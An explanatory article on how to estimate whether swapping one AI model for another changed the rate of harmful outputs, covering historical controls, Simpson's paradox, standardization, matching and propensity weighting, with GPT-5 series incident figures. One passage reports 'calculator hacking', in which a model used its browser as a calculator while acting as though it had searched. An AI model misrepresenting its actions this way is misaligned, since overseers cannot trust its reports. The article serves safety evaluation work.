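# Historical controls and matched comparisons for evaluating the safety of deployed AI models

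## What a safety comparison between two model versions has to establish

Historical controls and matched comparisons are ways to estimate how switching AI models changed the frequency of harmful or undesired behaviour when no group of users stayed on the old model. A historical control is a comparison group of cases that an earlier model handled at an earlier time. A concurrent control is a group that keeps using the old model while everyone else uses the new one. Both terms come from medicine, where researchers sometimes compare new patients with past ones because they cannot assign anyone to the older treatment. Companies that run AI assistants often have the same problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) drew on four deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5 series in ChatGPT between August 2025 and March 2026.

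In a hypothetical case, a developer runs an assistant and uses a classifier to flag every reply that breaks the developer's rules. During the old model's last month, the classifier flags 19 of every 100,000 replies. The developer then moves all users to a new model, and the following month the rate is about 37 per 100,000. The service produces millions of replies a month, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the increase. To decide whether to bring back the old model, the safety team needs to know whether the new model caused the increase, that is, whether the rate would have stayed near 19 if the old model had remained in use.

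According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a study has what methodologists call internal validity if one can credibly attribute the observed difference to the AI system rather than to something else that differed between the conditions. It lists outside events during the study and unannounced model updates among the threats to internal validity, and a before-and-after comparison is exposed to both.

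### Incidents, opportunities and rates

In such a comparison, an incident is one model output or action that a stated rule counts as harmful or undesired. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use the word more broadly for events that caused or could have caused real-world harm, and they note that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The narrower definition suits work with logs, because a developer can apply a rule to every logged reply but seldom learns what the user did afterwards. But the rule needs careful wording. In a pilot for MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers rated the severity of harm in ten incident reports. Their agreement score was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

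The incident rate is a fraction:

incident rate = number of incidents ÷ number of opportunities for an incident

The number of incidents alone cannot show whether a model became more harmful, because it also depends on how much the model was used. Suppose the old model in the invented case answered 10 million turns in its last month and the new one answered 5 million in its first. At 19 incidents per 100,000 turns, the old model produced 1,900 incidents. At 37 per 100,000, the new model produced 1,850, slightly fewer even though its rate was nearly twice as high.

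Volumes do change this much in practice. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that conducts video job interviews, and its weekly interviews nearly doubled between March and September 2026. With a constant failure rate, the agent would have produced almost twice as many failures per week by the end of that period.

Complaint counts also depend on how willing users are to report failures. In Zhang and Esposito's model, the expected number of complaints in a week is the number of sessions, times the probability that a session fails, times the probability that a user who met a failure reports it. Dividing by sessions removes the first factor but does not separate the other two, so complaints per session can rise because users have become more willing to complain. Public incident databases, which depend on voluntary submissions, are even less useful for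 this purpose because they have no record of the uses that produced no report.

Incident rates also depend on the unit of counting. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. Emotional attachment is therefore about twice as common as signs of psychosis or mania when counted by users, but three times as common when counted by messages. These figures describe what users wrote rather than what the model did wrong, but the unit affects incident rates too. At 19 incidents per 100,000 assistant turns, a service whose conversations average five assistant turns has about 95 incidents per 100,000 conversations. If conversations lengthen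 to ten turns, the figure becomes 190, even though each reply is as safe as before. Rates per 100,000 assistant turns avoid this problem, provided that the numerator and denominator cover the same traffic. Williams and colleagues, for example, excluded business accounts and conversations with file attachments, so their rates apply to the remaining traffic.

### Why the two periods differ

A covariate is a recorded feature of a case, such as its language, its topic or the tools available to the model, that may help predict incidents. Topic can be a strong predictor. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai, measured how often the assistant risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. The risk was moderate or higher in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development,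 which made up about 40% of all use. If ten percentage points of traffic moved from software to relationships and lifestyle, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.7 percentage points with no change in the model.

Confounding arises when a feature that influences the outcome also differs between the groups being compared. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives a medical example. Open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%), while a less invasive procedure succeeded in 289 of 350 (83%). Yet open surgery had the higher success rate both among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among patients with large stones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given the less invasive procedure mainly to patients with small stones, who tend to do well under either treatment. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

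Bottou and colleagues found a similar reversal in the logs of the Bing search engine. Users clicked the second advertisement on a page more often when the one above it had a high predicted click rate (7.5% against 6.2%). When the researchers split the pages by the second advertisement's own predicted click rate, the relation reversed in both groups. They warn that splitting the data removes only the confounders that somebody thought of and recorded, a limit that applies to any comparison from logs.

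A model launch is an unusually bad time for a clean comparison. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, points out that marketing campaigns, press coverage, customers' awareness of the update and seasonal demand all shift at about the same time as the model. Tribbia studies how much people use a product, but the same events could plausibly change what they ask of it, for example by bringing in new users, some of whom want to test the model's limits.

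*Who's in Charge?* found that the rate of conversations flagged for risk rose around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. High-risk topics had become a larger part of the traffic, which would raise the overall rate by itself. But the rates within those topics rose too, so the change in topics cannot fully explain the rise. The paper does not attribute it to any single cause. The increase within topics could come from a difference between the models or from a change in the people who bring those topics to the assistant.

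### Splitting the observed difference

The problem becomes easier to handle in symbols. Let R(m, t) stand for the incident rate of model m on the traffic of period t, where traffic means the requests together with the conditions in which the model answers them, such as its tools. Assume for now that the same rule and the same grader (the model, classifier or person that decides whether a case is an incident) apply in both periods. The developer observes R(new, after) and R(old, before), and the difference between them splits as follows:

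R(new, after) − R(old, before)
= [R(new, after) − R(old, after)] + [R(old, after) − R(old, before)]

The bracket with two different models is the model effect, which is the only part that answers the safety team's question. It is the change from having the new model answer the new traffic instead of the old model. The bracket with the old model twice is the traffic effect, which is how much the old model's rate would have changed between the two periods. The equation is always true because it adds and subtracts the same quantity.

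The counterfactual rate, R(old, after), is the incident rate the old model would have had on the traffic the new model received. No log contains this rate, because the old model never answered those requests. In the invented case, many different explanations are consistent with the observed difference of 18 per 100,000.

| Counterfactual rate | Model effect | Traffic effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
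| 19 | +18 | 0 | The new model caused the whole rise |
| 28 | +9 | +9 | The new model caused half of it |
| 37 | 0 | +18 | The models are equally safe on this traffic |
| 46 | −9 | +27 | The new model is safer, and the requests became riskier |

A plain before-and-after comparison assumes the top row, and evidence from production traffic gives little reason to do so. Williams and colleagues tracked the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour week by week. For the median category, the rate varied more within a single model's deployment than it changed from one deployment to the next. For the categories that varied most, the change between deployments was larger, so large jumps do occur when models are swapped. OpenAI also updated its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation) in the middle of deployments, so some of the variation may come from those updates and not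 from users. The source hardly matters for a before-and-after comparison, because the rate changed while the model stayed the same. Zhang and Esposito likewise found that their interview agent's reliability shifted materially in the periods between its engineers' updates.

One can also split the difference using the rate the new model would have had on the old traffic, R(new, before). A developer who wants a forecast before release has to use this rate, since the later traffic does not exist yet. The resulting model effect, R(new, before) − R(old, before), may differ from the one above. If the new model is weak on long tasks with many tools, and users rarely gave such tasks to the old model but often give them to the new one, the effect will look small on old traffic and large on new traffic. The counterfactual rate above uses the later traffic because a decision about whether to keep the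 new model in service concerns the traffic it receives now.

### The model and the service

Some of the new requests may exist only because the new model was released, since people give longer and riskier jobs to a more capable assistant. The equation counts the resulting incidents as part of the traffic effect, even though they would not have happened without the release. Whether that is right depends on which of two questions the developer is asking.

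One question is whether the new model behaves worse than the old one on the same requests. To answer it, evaluators compare model-level rates, which are the rates of incidents in each model's own outputs with requests and surroundings held fixed. OpenAI's alignment researchers made this kind of comparison by having five of the company's models each write a new final reply to the same sample of roughly 100,000 public conversations. As OpenAI describes it, a single grading model checked all the replies against 19 categories of undesired behaviour. Differences between the five models' results cannot come from differences between users, though public conversations may not resemble the traffic of a current product.

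The other question is whether the service as a whole now produces more incidents per 100,000 turns. This service-level rate depends on the model, the filters around it, the rules that send some conversations to a different model, and the users and what they ask. It is the relevant figure for anyone who wants to know how much harm the product does.

The answers can conflict. In the bottom row of the table, the new model produces 9 fewer incidents per 100,000 than the old one on the same requests, yet the service produces 18 more than it did before. If the riskier requests kept coming, bringing back the old model would make things worse. The reverse can also happen. An old model might produce 30 incidents per 100,000 turns with no filter, while its successor produces 40 on identical traffic but runs behind a new filter that stops half of them. Users would then see 20 incidents instead of 30.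 The service has improved even though the model is worse, and anyone who uses the new model without the filter gets the rate of 40.

OpenAI's announcement of October 2025 mixes service-level and model-level comparisons. The company updated ChatGPT's default model and, around the same time, expanded access to crisis hotlines and began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It estimated that unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% as the improved model and additional safeguards rolled out. This service-level figure doesn't separate the model's effect from that of the safeguards. OpenAI also compared the models on a fixed set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The share of replies that met its standard rose from 77% to 91%, so failures fell by about three fifths, from 23% to 9%. This is evidence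 that the model itself improved, but OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to provoke failures, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

### Where a comparison group can come from

A developer can estimate the missing counterfactual rate in three ways. It can use the old model's recorded rates from before the swap, either as they are or adjusted to the new mix of cases. It can run logged traffic through a different model, for instance by having the old model answer requests that the new one received. Or it can keep some users on the old model and compare the two groups over the same weeks.

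Keeping a randomly chosen group on the old model is the strongest of these designs, because random assignment balances both recorded and unrecorded confounders. Such a group is often missing because, according to Tribbia, a global rollout reaches everyone at once, running a second model in production takes engineering effort, and companies do not like to withhold a better version from some of their customers. Bottou and colleagues note that such experiments typically take a couple of months.

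Developers are more reluctant to randomize users between models when safety is at stake. A developer that expects a new model to cut bad replies to suicidal users by more than half will find it hard to justify leaving a random share of those users with the old one just to measure the difference. Once the developer has retired the old model and no longer has a copy it can run, it cannot replay new requests through that model either. It then has only the record of what the old model did while in service.

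## Using the previous model's incident rate as a historical control

The simplest way to use that record is to treat the old model's last known rate as the counterfactual rate and divide the new model's rate by it. In the invented case, 37 divided by 19 gives a rate ratio of about 1.9, and the developer reports that incidents have nearly doubled.

The ratio splits much as the difference did:

R(new, after) ÷ R(old, before)
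= [R(new, after) ÷ R(old, after)] × [R(old, after) ÷ R(old, before)]

The design assumes that the last bracket equals 1. If riskier requests alone would have raised the old model's rate by 40%, the new model's true ratio is about 1.4 instead of 1.9.

### What medicine learned from historical controls

Doctors regularly used historical controls until the mid-1970s. *The Clinical Trial* includes a count of treatment trials reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Historical controls appeared in 22% of them in 1974, 13% in 1975, and at most 2% in each year from 1976 to 1979. The share of trials that were randomized rose from 27% in 1974 to 57% in 1979.

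In 1982, medical researchers compared trials of six treatments that had each been tested against both historical controls (past patients) and randomly assigned controls. The new treatment came out ahead in 44 of the 56 historically controlled trials (79%) but in only 10 of the 50 randomized ones (20%). Patients on the new treatments did about equally well in both kinds of trial. The results differed because the past patients had generally fared worse than the randomly assigned controls. Adjusting for recorded differences between patients, where the data allowed it, changed little.

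*A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* suggests some reasons why historical controls favour new treatments. Trials may admit patients under stricter criteria than ordinary practice does, and general care improves over the years, so a new treatment gets credit for healthier patients and better care. *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials* compared the results that investigators had expected in their control groups with the actual results, using childhood cancer trials published up to July 2013. It also concluded that historically controlled studies are biased in favour of the new treatment.

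For AI models, the bias could go in either direction. Curious users who test a new model's limits would make it look worse than it is, while a launch that first reaches business customers, who mostly ask for help with work, would make it look better. Adjustment has the same weakness as it does in medicine. *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* objects that using historical controls comes close to assuming that researchers already know everything that determines how patients respond.

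The objection is weaker when the effect is very large. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, by Peto and Pike, accepts that historical controls may be enough if a treatment cures almost everyone who would previously have died. The gene therapy Zolgensma came close to this. *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* (Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues, 2021) reports that 90% of the treated infants were alive without permanent ventilation, compared with 25% in the records of 23 untreated patients. The paper identifies 45 approvals between 2000 and 2019, including Zolgensma's, in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a comparison group from outside the trial.

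Model releases sometimes produce changes this clear. GPT-5.1 introduced what Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. They knew of no such problem in the previous model, and it is hard to think of a change in users that would create one. But a change in traffic could plausibly produce a ratio of 1.9.

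### Pocock's conditions applied to a model release

In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed six conditions that a historical control group should meet. *Summarising salient information on historical controls* (Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues, 2020) reprints and updates them. The table gives each condition with a counterpart for AI models and a judgement of how often a developer can expect to meet it.

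| Pocock's condition | Counterpart for a model release | Usually met? |
|---|---|---|
| Past patients received a precisely defined standard treatment, the same one that the current control group receives | The old rate comes from one fixed version of the old model, with the system prompt, filters and tools the service has now | No |
| They took part in a recent study with the same eligibility rules | The record covers recent weeks and the same products and account types | Often |
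| Researchers evaluated the treatment by the same methods | The same incident definition and the same grader apply to both periods | Only if the developer regrades old conversations |
| Important patient characteristics have a comparable distribution | Users, languages, topics and tool use are similar | Seldom |
| The same organization ran the earlier study, with largely the same investigators | The same company collected both records with the same logging system | Yes, within one company |
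| Nothing else suggests that the two groups should have different results | No publicity, new feature or jump in usage accompanies the swap | Almost never |

Pocock illustrated the last condition with recruitment. If patients join the new study faster than they joined the old one, the earlier investigators may have been less enthusiastic and may have selected patients differently. Launches are meant to attract users, but a jump in weekly users after one is a similar warning that the two models' users may differ.

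The condition about fixed treatment fails less visibly. When a system prompt changes during a deployment, as OpenAI's did, the incident rate recorded under a single model name averages over several configurations. Adding a new filter on the day the models are swapped also breaks the condition.

Developers have the most control over measurement. A rate copied from an old dashboard depends on the grader in use that month, which may have changed since. Williams and colleagues avoided this problem by using GPT-5 Thinking, with fixed instructions for each category, to label conversations from all four deployments they studied. A developer can do this only if it has kept the conversations as well as the totals.

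Jahanshahi and colleagues point out that Pocock wrote his conditions for a milder use of old data. He wanted to add past patients to a smaller randomized control group so that a trial would need fewer new ones. Researchers running such a trial can still see whether the current control patients do much better or worse than the past ones. A developer that has moved every user to the new model can't make this check, so it has more reason than Pocock to be strict about the conditions.

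Medical data rarely satisfy the conditions exactly either. Hatswell and colleagues therefore replace the pass-or-fail list with questions about how the studies differ. They ask researchers to list patient characteristics side by side, including those that do not predict the outcome, because a difference in one of these can be a sign of other differences that nobody recorded. For an AI assistant, the share of users on mobile phones may be unrelated to incidents, but if it moves from 40% to 60% in a month, the users have probably changed in other ways too.

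Pocock's conditions for a historical control are sometimes nearly met. To support a new use of the epilepsy drug Lamictal XR, the manufacturer compared 223 patients with the control groups of eight earlier trials of similar design. Jahanshahi and colleagues describe how FDA staff used Pocock's conditions to check the comparison, looking at the medicines patients were already taking, regional differences and how each study had calculated its results. The agency's advisers voted 14 to 0 to accept the control group.

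### Fixing the comparison in advance

The FDA's non-binding draft guidance, *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023), covers trials that compare people on a new treatment with people outside the trial. Under the draft, researchers should choose the outside group and the method of analysis before the trial begins, not after seeing how the treated patients did. According to CenterWatch's *FDA Guidance Allows Alternative Data Sources for External Control Arms*, the details to settle beforehand include the data sources, eligibility criteria, period of exposure to the treatment, outcomes, analysis plan and handling of missing data.

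The approval of Defitelio, a drug for a liver complication of stem-cell transplants, shows why researchers should choose a historical control group before they see results. Jahanshahi and colleagues recount that the company narrowed its historical group from 6,867 patients to 123 and then to 32. It made the last cut after an interim analysis, because survival in the larger group was well above the rate in the medical literature. There may have been good medical grounds for this cut, but the researchers already knew how the comparison was going when they made it. FDA reviewers commented on both the small group and the risk of a false positive. The agency approved the drug because several other sources of evidence agreed.

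An analysis plan for a model release would name the comparison model, the weeks of traffic, the excluded accounts, the grader version and the increase in incident rate that would prompt action. Each of these choices can change the result. A team that picks its baseline month after seeing the new model's rate can usually find one that makes the new model look acceptable.

The FDA draft does not cover comparisons that use summary figures instead of individual patients' records. Summary figures are often all that a developer has published about an old model, and errors in them are hard to notice. In their forecasting study, Williams and colleagues had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 turns, when the correct figure was 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate was 322.3, which is more than four times the mistaken baseline but about a fifth higher than the correct one. The researchers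 found and corrected the error, but an outsider with only the published number could not have done so.

### Production rates across four GPT-5 releases

Williams and colleagues also provide an unusually complete public record of incident rates for successive models. The table shows the rates for three of their categories, in incidents per 100,000 assistant turns. The non-violent wrongdoing category covers help with illegal conduct that involves no direct physical violence.

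| Model | Sampling window | Conversations | Hate | Sexual content involving minors | Non-violent wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug – 11 Nov 2025 (97 days) | about 200,000 | 11.4 | 2.4 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov – 9 Dec 2025 (28 days) | about 200,000 | 38.0 | 9.4 | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 – 31 Jan 2026 (52 days) | about 200,000 | 17.8 | 7.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 – 26 Mar 2026 (15 days) | about 700,000 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 11.4 |

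Two of Pocock's conditions hold well here, since one company collected all the data and one grading model labelled them. But the two rates cover very different periods. GPT-5's rate is an average over more than three months, including the end of the summer holidays and the start of the school year. GPT-5.4's rate comes from two weeks in March, and the researchers started counting a week after release, which leaves out the days when people are most likely to be trying out a new model. Rates also vary from week to week for the same model, so a two-week period could easily be unusual.

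The number of conversations also affects how certain each rate is. The graders labelled one reply per conversation, so GPT-5's rate of 2.4 per 100,000 in about 200,000 conversations corresponds to roughly five incidents. If the sample had happened to contain eight, the rate would have been 4.0. GPT-5.4's rate is less uncertain because it is based on about 86 incidents. Confidence intervals, which express this uncertainty, are wide for the earliest model in the series.

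Even so, the previous model's rate is a fairly good forecast of the next one's. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2's rate as a naive prediction of GPT-5.4's and compared it with their own method, in which the new model answers logged requests before release. Their method was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but no more accurate on average. In 9 of the 20 categories, GPT-5.4's rate stayed within a factor of 1.5 of GPT-5.2's. In the other 11, where the rate changed more and a safety team most needs a good comparison, the naive prediction was less accurate than their method in 8.

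### The moving baseline

If a developer always compares a new model with its immediate predecessor, the baseline changes with every release. GPT-5.4's rate of sexual content involving minors is 1.7 times GPT-5.2's but 5.1 times GPT-5's. GPT-5.2 looked like an improvement when it replaced GPT-5.1, since the rate fell from 9.4 to 7.2, but its rate was still three times GPT-5's.

The hate figures depend even more on the choice of baseline. GPT-5.4's rate is 2.2 times GPT-5.2's, almost the same as GPT-5.1's, and 3.4 times GPT-5's, so a report could truthfully describe the model as much worse or roughly unchanged. Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide progress. Non-violent wrongdoing fell by only about 14% at the last step but by 63% over the whole series.

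Small increases can add up without any single release looking alarming. Suppose a developer allows a release if the incident rate rises by no more than 25% over the previous model. Starting from 19 incidents per 100,000 turns, four releases that each use the full allowance bring the rate to 46, nearly two and a half times the starting rate.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same problem at a larger scale. Developers often justify a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds relative to some baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. With post-AI baselines, each model may appear to add little risk while the total grows to an unacceptable level. The paper finds that developers'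 safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and it recommends that developers state their choice. An incident rate measures only part of the risk that models add to the world, but small increases in it can add up in the same way when each model is compared only with the previous one.

This is the argument for measuring every later release against a fixed reference model, such as GPT-5 in the table. Gradual increases in the incident rate then stay visible, and shipping a worse model doesn't reset the baseline.

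Using the latest previous model as the control also has practical advantages. A developer would normally bring that model back if the new one turned out badly, so it is the relevant comparison for that decision. Its traffic is the most recent, and its filters and tools are the closest to the current ones. An older reference model served people who may since have left, and it may have lacked the tools involved in many of today's incidents. Over time, changes in traffic account for more of the difference between its incident rate and the newest model's. The fivefold rise above therefore does not show that the models themselves became five times worse.

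A fixed reference also carries any chance error in the first measurement into every later comparison. If GPT-5's count of about five incidents was low by chance, every later model will look worse than it should. The reference model's rate, whether low or high, also does not establish what rate is acceptable for it or its successors. A ceiling on incidents per 100,000 turns avoids tying the standard to a particular model, but it still depends on a stable grader and does not show whether a model or its users caused a breach.

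A developer should report both comparisons, using the latest model to decide whether to roll back and the fixed one to watch for a trend. To keep the fixed reference model usable, the developer should store a representative sample of its conversations, where privacy rules permit, so that each new grader can relabel them. A developer that also keeps a working copy of the reference model can later test how much of the trend comes from changes in traffic.

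### When a model name covers several models

Either comparison requires knowing which model produced the old rate. A name such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet may not identify it, because providers can change the system behind the name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines the public documentation of nine companies that sell API access to their own models. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects the system's behaviour and is not publicly disclosed.

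All nine companies offered identifiers with a date or version number, but only five documented an identifier that customers can pin to keep requests going to the same version. Two published a central list showing which dated version each general name currently points to. The paper's text lists four companies that document changes in behaviour for individual versions, but its score for that question is three. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one in the published safety evaluation.

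DeepSeek's identifier "deepseek-chat", for example, stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. A researcher who collected replies under that name throughout the period and used the average as a historical control would be comparing the new model with a mixture of its predecessors. DeepSeek listed these changes in its release notes, so a researcher could split the record by date, but this is impossible when a developer doesn't announce its changes.

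Chatbot users know even less. Seven of the nine companies ran a chatbot alongside their API, and none of the seven disclosed which dated version the chatbot used.

One person scored all the companies, and a co-author then checked the evidence for each score. The study used only public material, so a company with a low score may still keep track of its versions internally. The developer's own analysts can look up which model answered a request, but they also need more than the model's name. Each logged reply should therefore also record the versions of the system prompt, the safety classifiers and the routing rules.

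A model's incident rate can also depend on the service that hosts it. Abraham and Bucknall note that, by default, Microsoft's Azure applies content filters to GPT-5 that OpenAI's own API does not. They found the strongest safeguard at Replicate, which hosts other developers' models. Replicate labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents, and keeps old versions available. An evaluator who records the hash can confirm months later that the comparison model is bit-for-bit identical.

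## Matching and weighting old cases to resemble new ones

A developer may know exactly which model produced an old incident rate, but that model answered a different mix of requests than its successor receives. Statisticians have several ways to correct for this, all of which compare new cases with old cases that have similar covariates and use old records to estimate the counterfactual rate, R(old, after).

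### Standardizing to the new mix

The simplest method is to sort cases into groups, called strata, and compare the models within each one. Suppose the assistant in the invented case handles plain chat and tool use. Tool use means any conversation in which the product lets the model browse the web or run code. Rates in the table are incidents per 100,000 turns.

| | Share of old traffic | Share of new traffic | Old model's rate | New model's rate |
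|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 90% | 60% | 10 | 8 |
| Tool use | 10% | 40% | 100 | 80 |
| All traffic | 100% | 100% | 19 | 36.8 |

Each overall rate is an average of the two rates above it, weighted by share of traffic. The old model's overall rate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19, and the new model's is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 80 = 36.8. The overall rate nearly doubled even though the new model has the lower rate on both kinds of traffic, which is Simpson's paradox again.

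Direct standardization combines the old model's rates with the new model's traffic:

estimated R(old, after)
= sum over strata of (share of new traffic in the stratum × old model's rate in the stratum)
= 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46

On the new traffic, the old model would have produced 46 incidents per 100,000 turns. The new model produces 36.8, which is 20% fewer. The change of model therefore lowered the rate by 9.2 incidents per 100,000 turns, while the change in traffic raised it by 27.

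The formula assumes that, within each stratum, the old model would have had the same incident rate on the new requests as on the old ones. This assumption fails if a stratum contains requests with different incident rates and their mix changes. Suppose half of the old tool conversations involved browsing, at 40 incidents per 100,000 turns, and half involved running code, at 160. Together they average 100, as in the table. If browsing makes up 80% of the new tool conversations, the old model's rate on them would have been 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 160 = 64. The counterfactual rate then drops from 46 to 31.6, and the new model's rate is about 16% higher than the old model's would have been.

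Finer strata reduce this problem until too few cases remain in each stratum. Ten covariates with four values each define more than a million strata, most of which would contain no incidents.

### Exact and coarsened matching

Matching makes the same comparison case by case. For each new case, an analyst finds the old cases with identical covariates and compares the outcomes. If Y is 1 for an incident and 0 otherwise, the exact matching estimate is:

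model effect = average over new cases of (Y of the new case − average Y of the old cases with the same covariates)

In the example, each new tool conversation gets a comparison rate of 100 and each plain chat gets 10, so the average is 46 again. *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching* (King and Nielsen, 2019) sets out the assumptions that make this estimate unbiased. One is overlap, meaning that old cases exist for every kind of new case. Another is unconfoundedness, meaning that among cases with the same covariates, knowing a case's period must give no further information about how either model would have handled it.

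King and Nielsen note that exact matches for every case are rare in real data. Few old conversations will share a new one's language, topic and account age to the day. Coarsened exact matching therefore groups covariate values into broader categories, then matches exactly on those categories. An analyst might sort account age into under a week, a week to a year, and over a year. Wide ranges can hide differences between the old and new cases within them, while narrow ranges leave more new cases without a match.

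Alternatively, the analyst can pair each new case with the nearest old one. Analysts often measure nearness with Mahalanobis distance, which scales each covariate by how much it varies and accounts for correlations between covariates. The analyst also sets a caliper, the largest distance at which two cases still count as a match.

One-to-one matching can fail to correct for differences between old and new cases if each old case may be used only once. In equal samples of old and new conversations from the example, the new sample contains four times as many tool conversations as the old one, so three quarters of the new tool conversations have to be paired with old plain chats. Every old case ends up in a pair, so the matched old rate is still 19 and the matching has corrected nothing. According to *On the inconsistency of matching without replacement* (2019), the usual confidence intervals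 do not capture this kind of bias. Reusing old cases avoids it, as does drawing on a much larger pool of them.

### Propensity scores and weights

With many covariates, close matches on all of them become hard to find. A propensity score replaces them with a single number. In medicine it is the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives the treatment. Here it is the probability that a case comes from the new period:

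e(x) = P(new period | covariates x)

Analysts usually estimate the propensity score with logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from the covariates. In equal samples of old and new traffic, the score is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 for tool use and 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4 for plain chat.

*Tuning-parameter-free optimal propensity score matching approach for causal inference* (2022) credits Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) with showing that if adjusting for all the covariates would remove the confounding, adjusting for the propensity score alone is enough. An analyst can group cases into strata by score range or match cases whose scores are close.

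In a model swap, the date alone determines which model answers a request, whereas a patient's propensity score describes a decision that could have gone the other way. The date can't be one of the covariates, because every new case would then have a score of 1 and no old counterpart. If users behave differently in December for reasons that no other covariate records, the score won't correct for the difference. The estimate can also be wrong if the regression has the wrong form, for example if it omits an interaction between language and product.

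Weighting uses the score without pairing anything. Each old case receives the weight

w(x) = e(x) ÷ (1 − e(x))

so old cases that look like new ones count for more. A plain chat gets a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 2/3 and a tool conversation gets 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Out of every 100 old conversations, the 90 plain chats then count as 60 and the 10 tool conversations count as 40, which is exactly the new mix. The weighted old rate is 46.

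Weighting needs the same assumptions as matching, along with a correct model of the score. Its estimates become unstable when scores approach 1. An old case with a score of 0.99 has a weight of 99, so one incident in such a case can dominate the result. A weighted sample also carries less information than an unweighted sample of the same size.

### Doubly robust estimation

An analyst can guard against a bad score model by adding a model of the incidents. Let m(x) be the predicted probability that the old model produces an incident on a case with covariates x. The analyst trains m on old cases, applies it to the new ones, and then corrects the result using the prediction errors on the old cases:

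estimated R(old, after)
= average of m(x) over new cases + weighted average of (Y − m(x)) over old cases

The weights are the ones from the previous formula. The estimate is called doubly robust because, in large samples, it is right if either the weights or the predictions are right.

Suppose the model predicts 19 incidents per 100,000 for every case, regardless of tool use. Its errors are 10 − 19 = −9 for plain chat and 100 − 19 = +81 for tool use. With the correct weights, the average error is 0.6 × (−9) + 0.4 × 81 = 27, and adding this to the predicted 19 gives the correct estimate of 46. If instead the predictions are right but the weights are all equal, the average prediction for the new cases is already 46 and the errors average zero, so the estimate is still 46. If both are wrong in these ways, the errors average 0.9 × (−9) + 0.1 × 81 = 0, and the estimate is 19.

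If the logs lack an important covariate, neither model can use it, so both are likely to fail. Rare incidents also make m hard to train, because a few dozen examples are not much data.

### Which covariates to use

All of these methods can give a wrong answer if the analyst adjusts for the wrong variables. King and Nielsen suggest including any variable that precedes the treatment and is known to affect the outcome or the group a case belongs to. When one model replaces another, a variable belongs in the match only if the model could not have changed it.

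Cases can be matched on language, product, account age, tool access and the text of the first user message, because these all exist before the model writes anything. They can be matched on topic only if the topic classifier uses the first message alone, since the rest of the conversation includes the model's replies. They should not be matched on whether the model called a tool, because that is also part of the model's behavior.

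Matching and weighting should not use conversation length, later user turns or complaints, because the model itself can affect them. For example, suppose that users send the same first messages in both periods, but the new model ends most of its replies with a question, which keeps people talking. Both models produce 10 incidents per 100,000 turns in short conversations and 100 in long ones. Long conversations account for 20% of turns under the old model and 50% under the new one.

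- Old model: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28
- New model: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55
- Old model standardized to the new mix of lengths: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55

The new model nearly doubled the incident rate by making conversations longer. An analyst who matches on conversation length finds the same incident rate, 55, for both models and wrongly concludes that nothing changed.

The same arithmetic gave the right answer for tool access, so the analyst can't tell from the numbers alone which adjustment is legitimate. The analyst has to know whether the users or the model lengthened the conversations. Often both did, since users may also have brought longer tasks. The first message usually gives some idea of a task's length and is a safer covariate than the length of the conversation that followed.

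Matching on later user turns causes a similar problem because they respond to what the model wrote. For example, a user may try to get around the rules only after a refusal. Matching on complaints is worse because many complaints result from incidents, so it pairs new conversations that went wrong with old ones that also went wrong.

### Matching on the text of a request

The first message is probably the most informative covariate in the log, but no two messages are quite alike. *Matching with Text Data* (2018) describes an easy case, in which the analyst knows in advance which words matter and can give each message a yes-or-no covariate for whether it contains them. It also describes a harder case, in which users can express a feature such as distress in many ways, so the analyst needs a more general description of the text.

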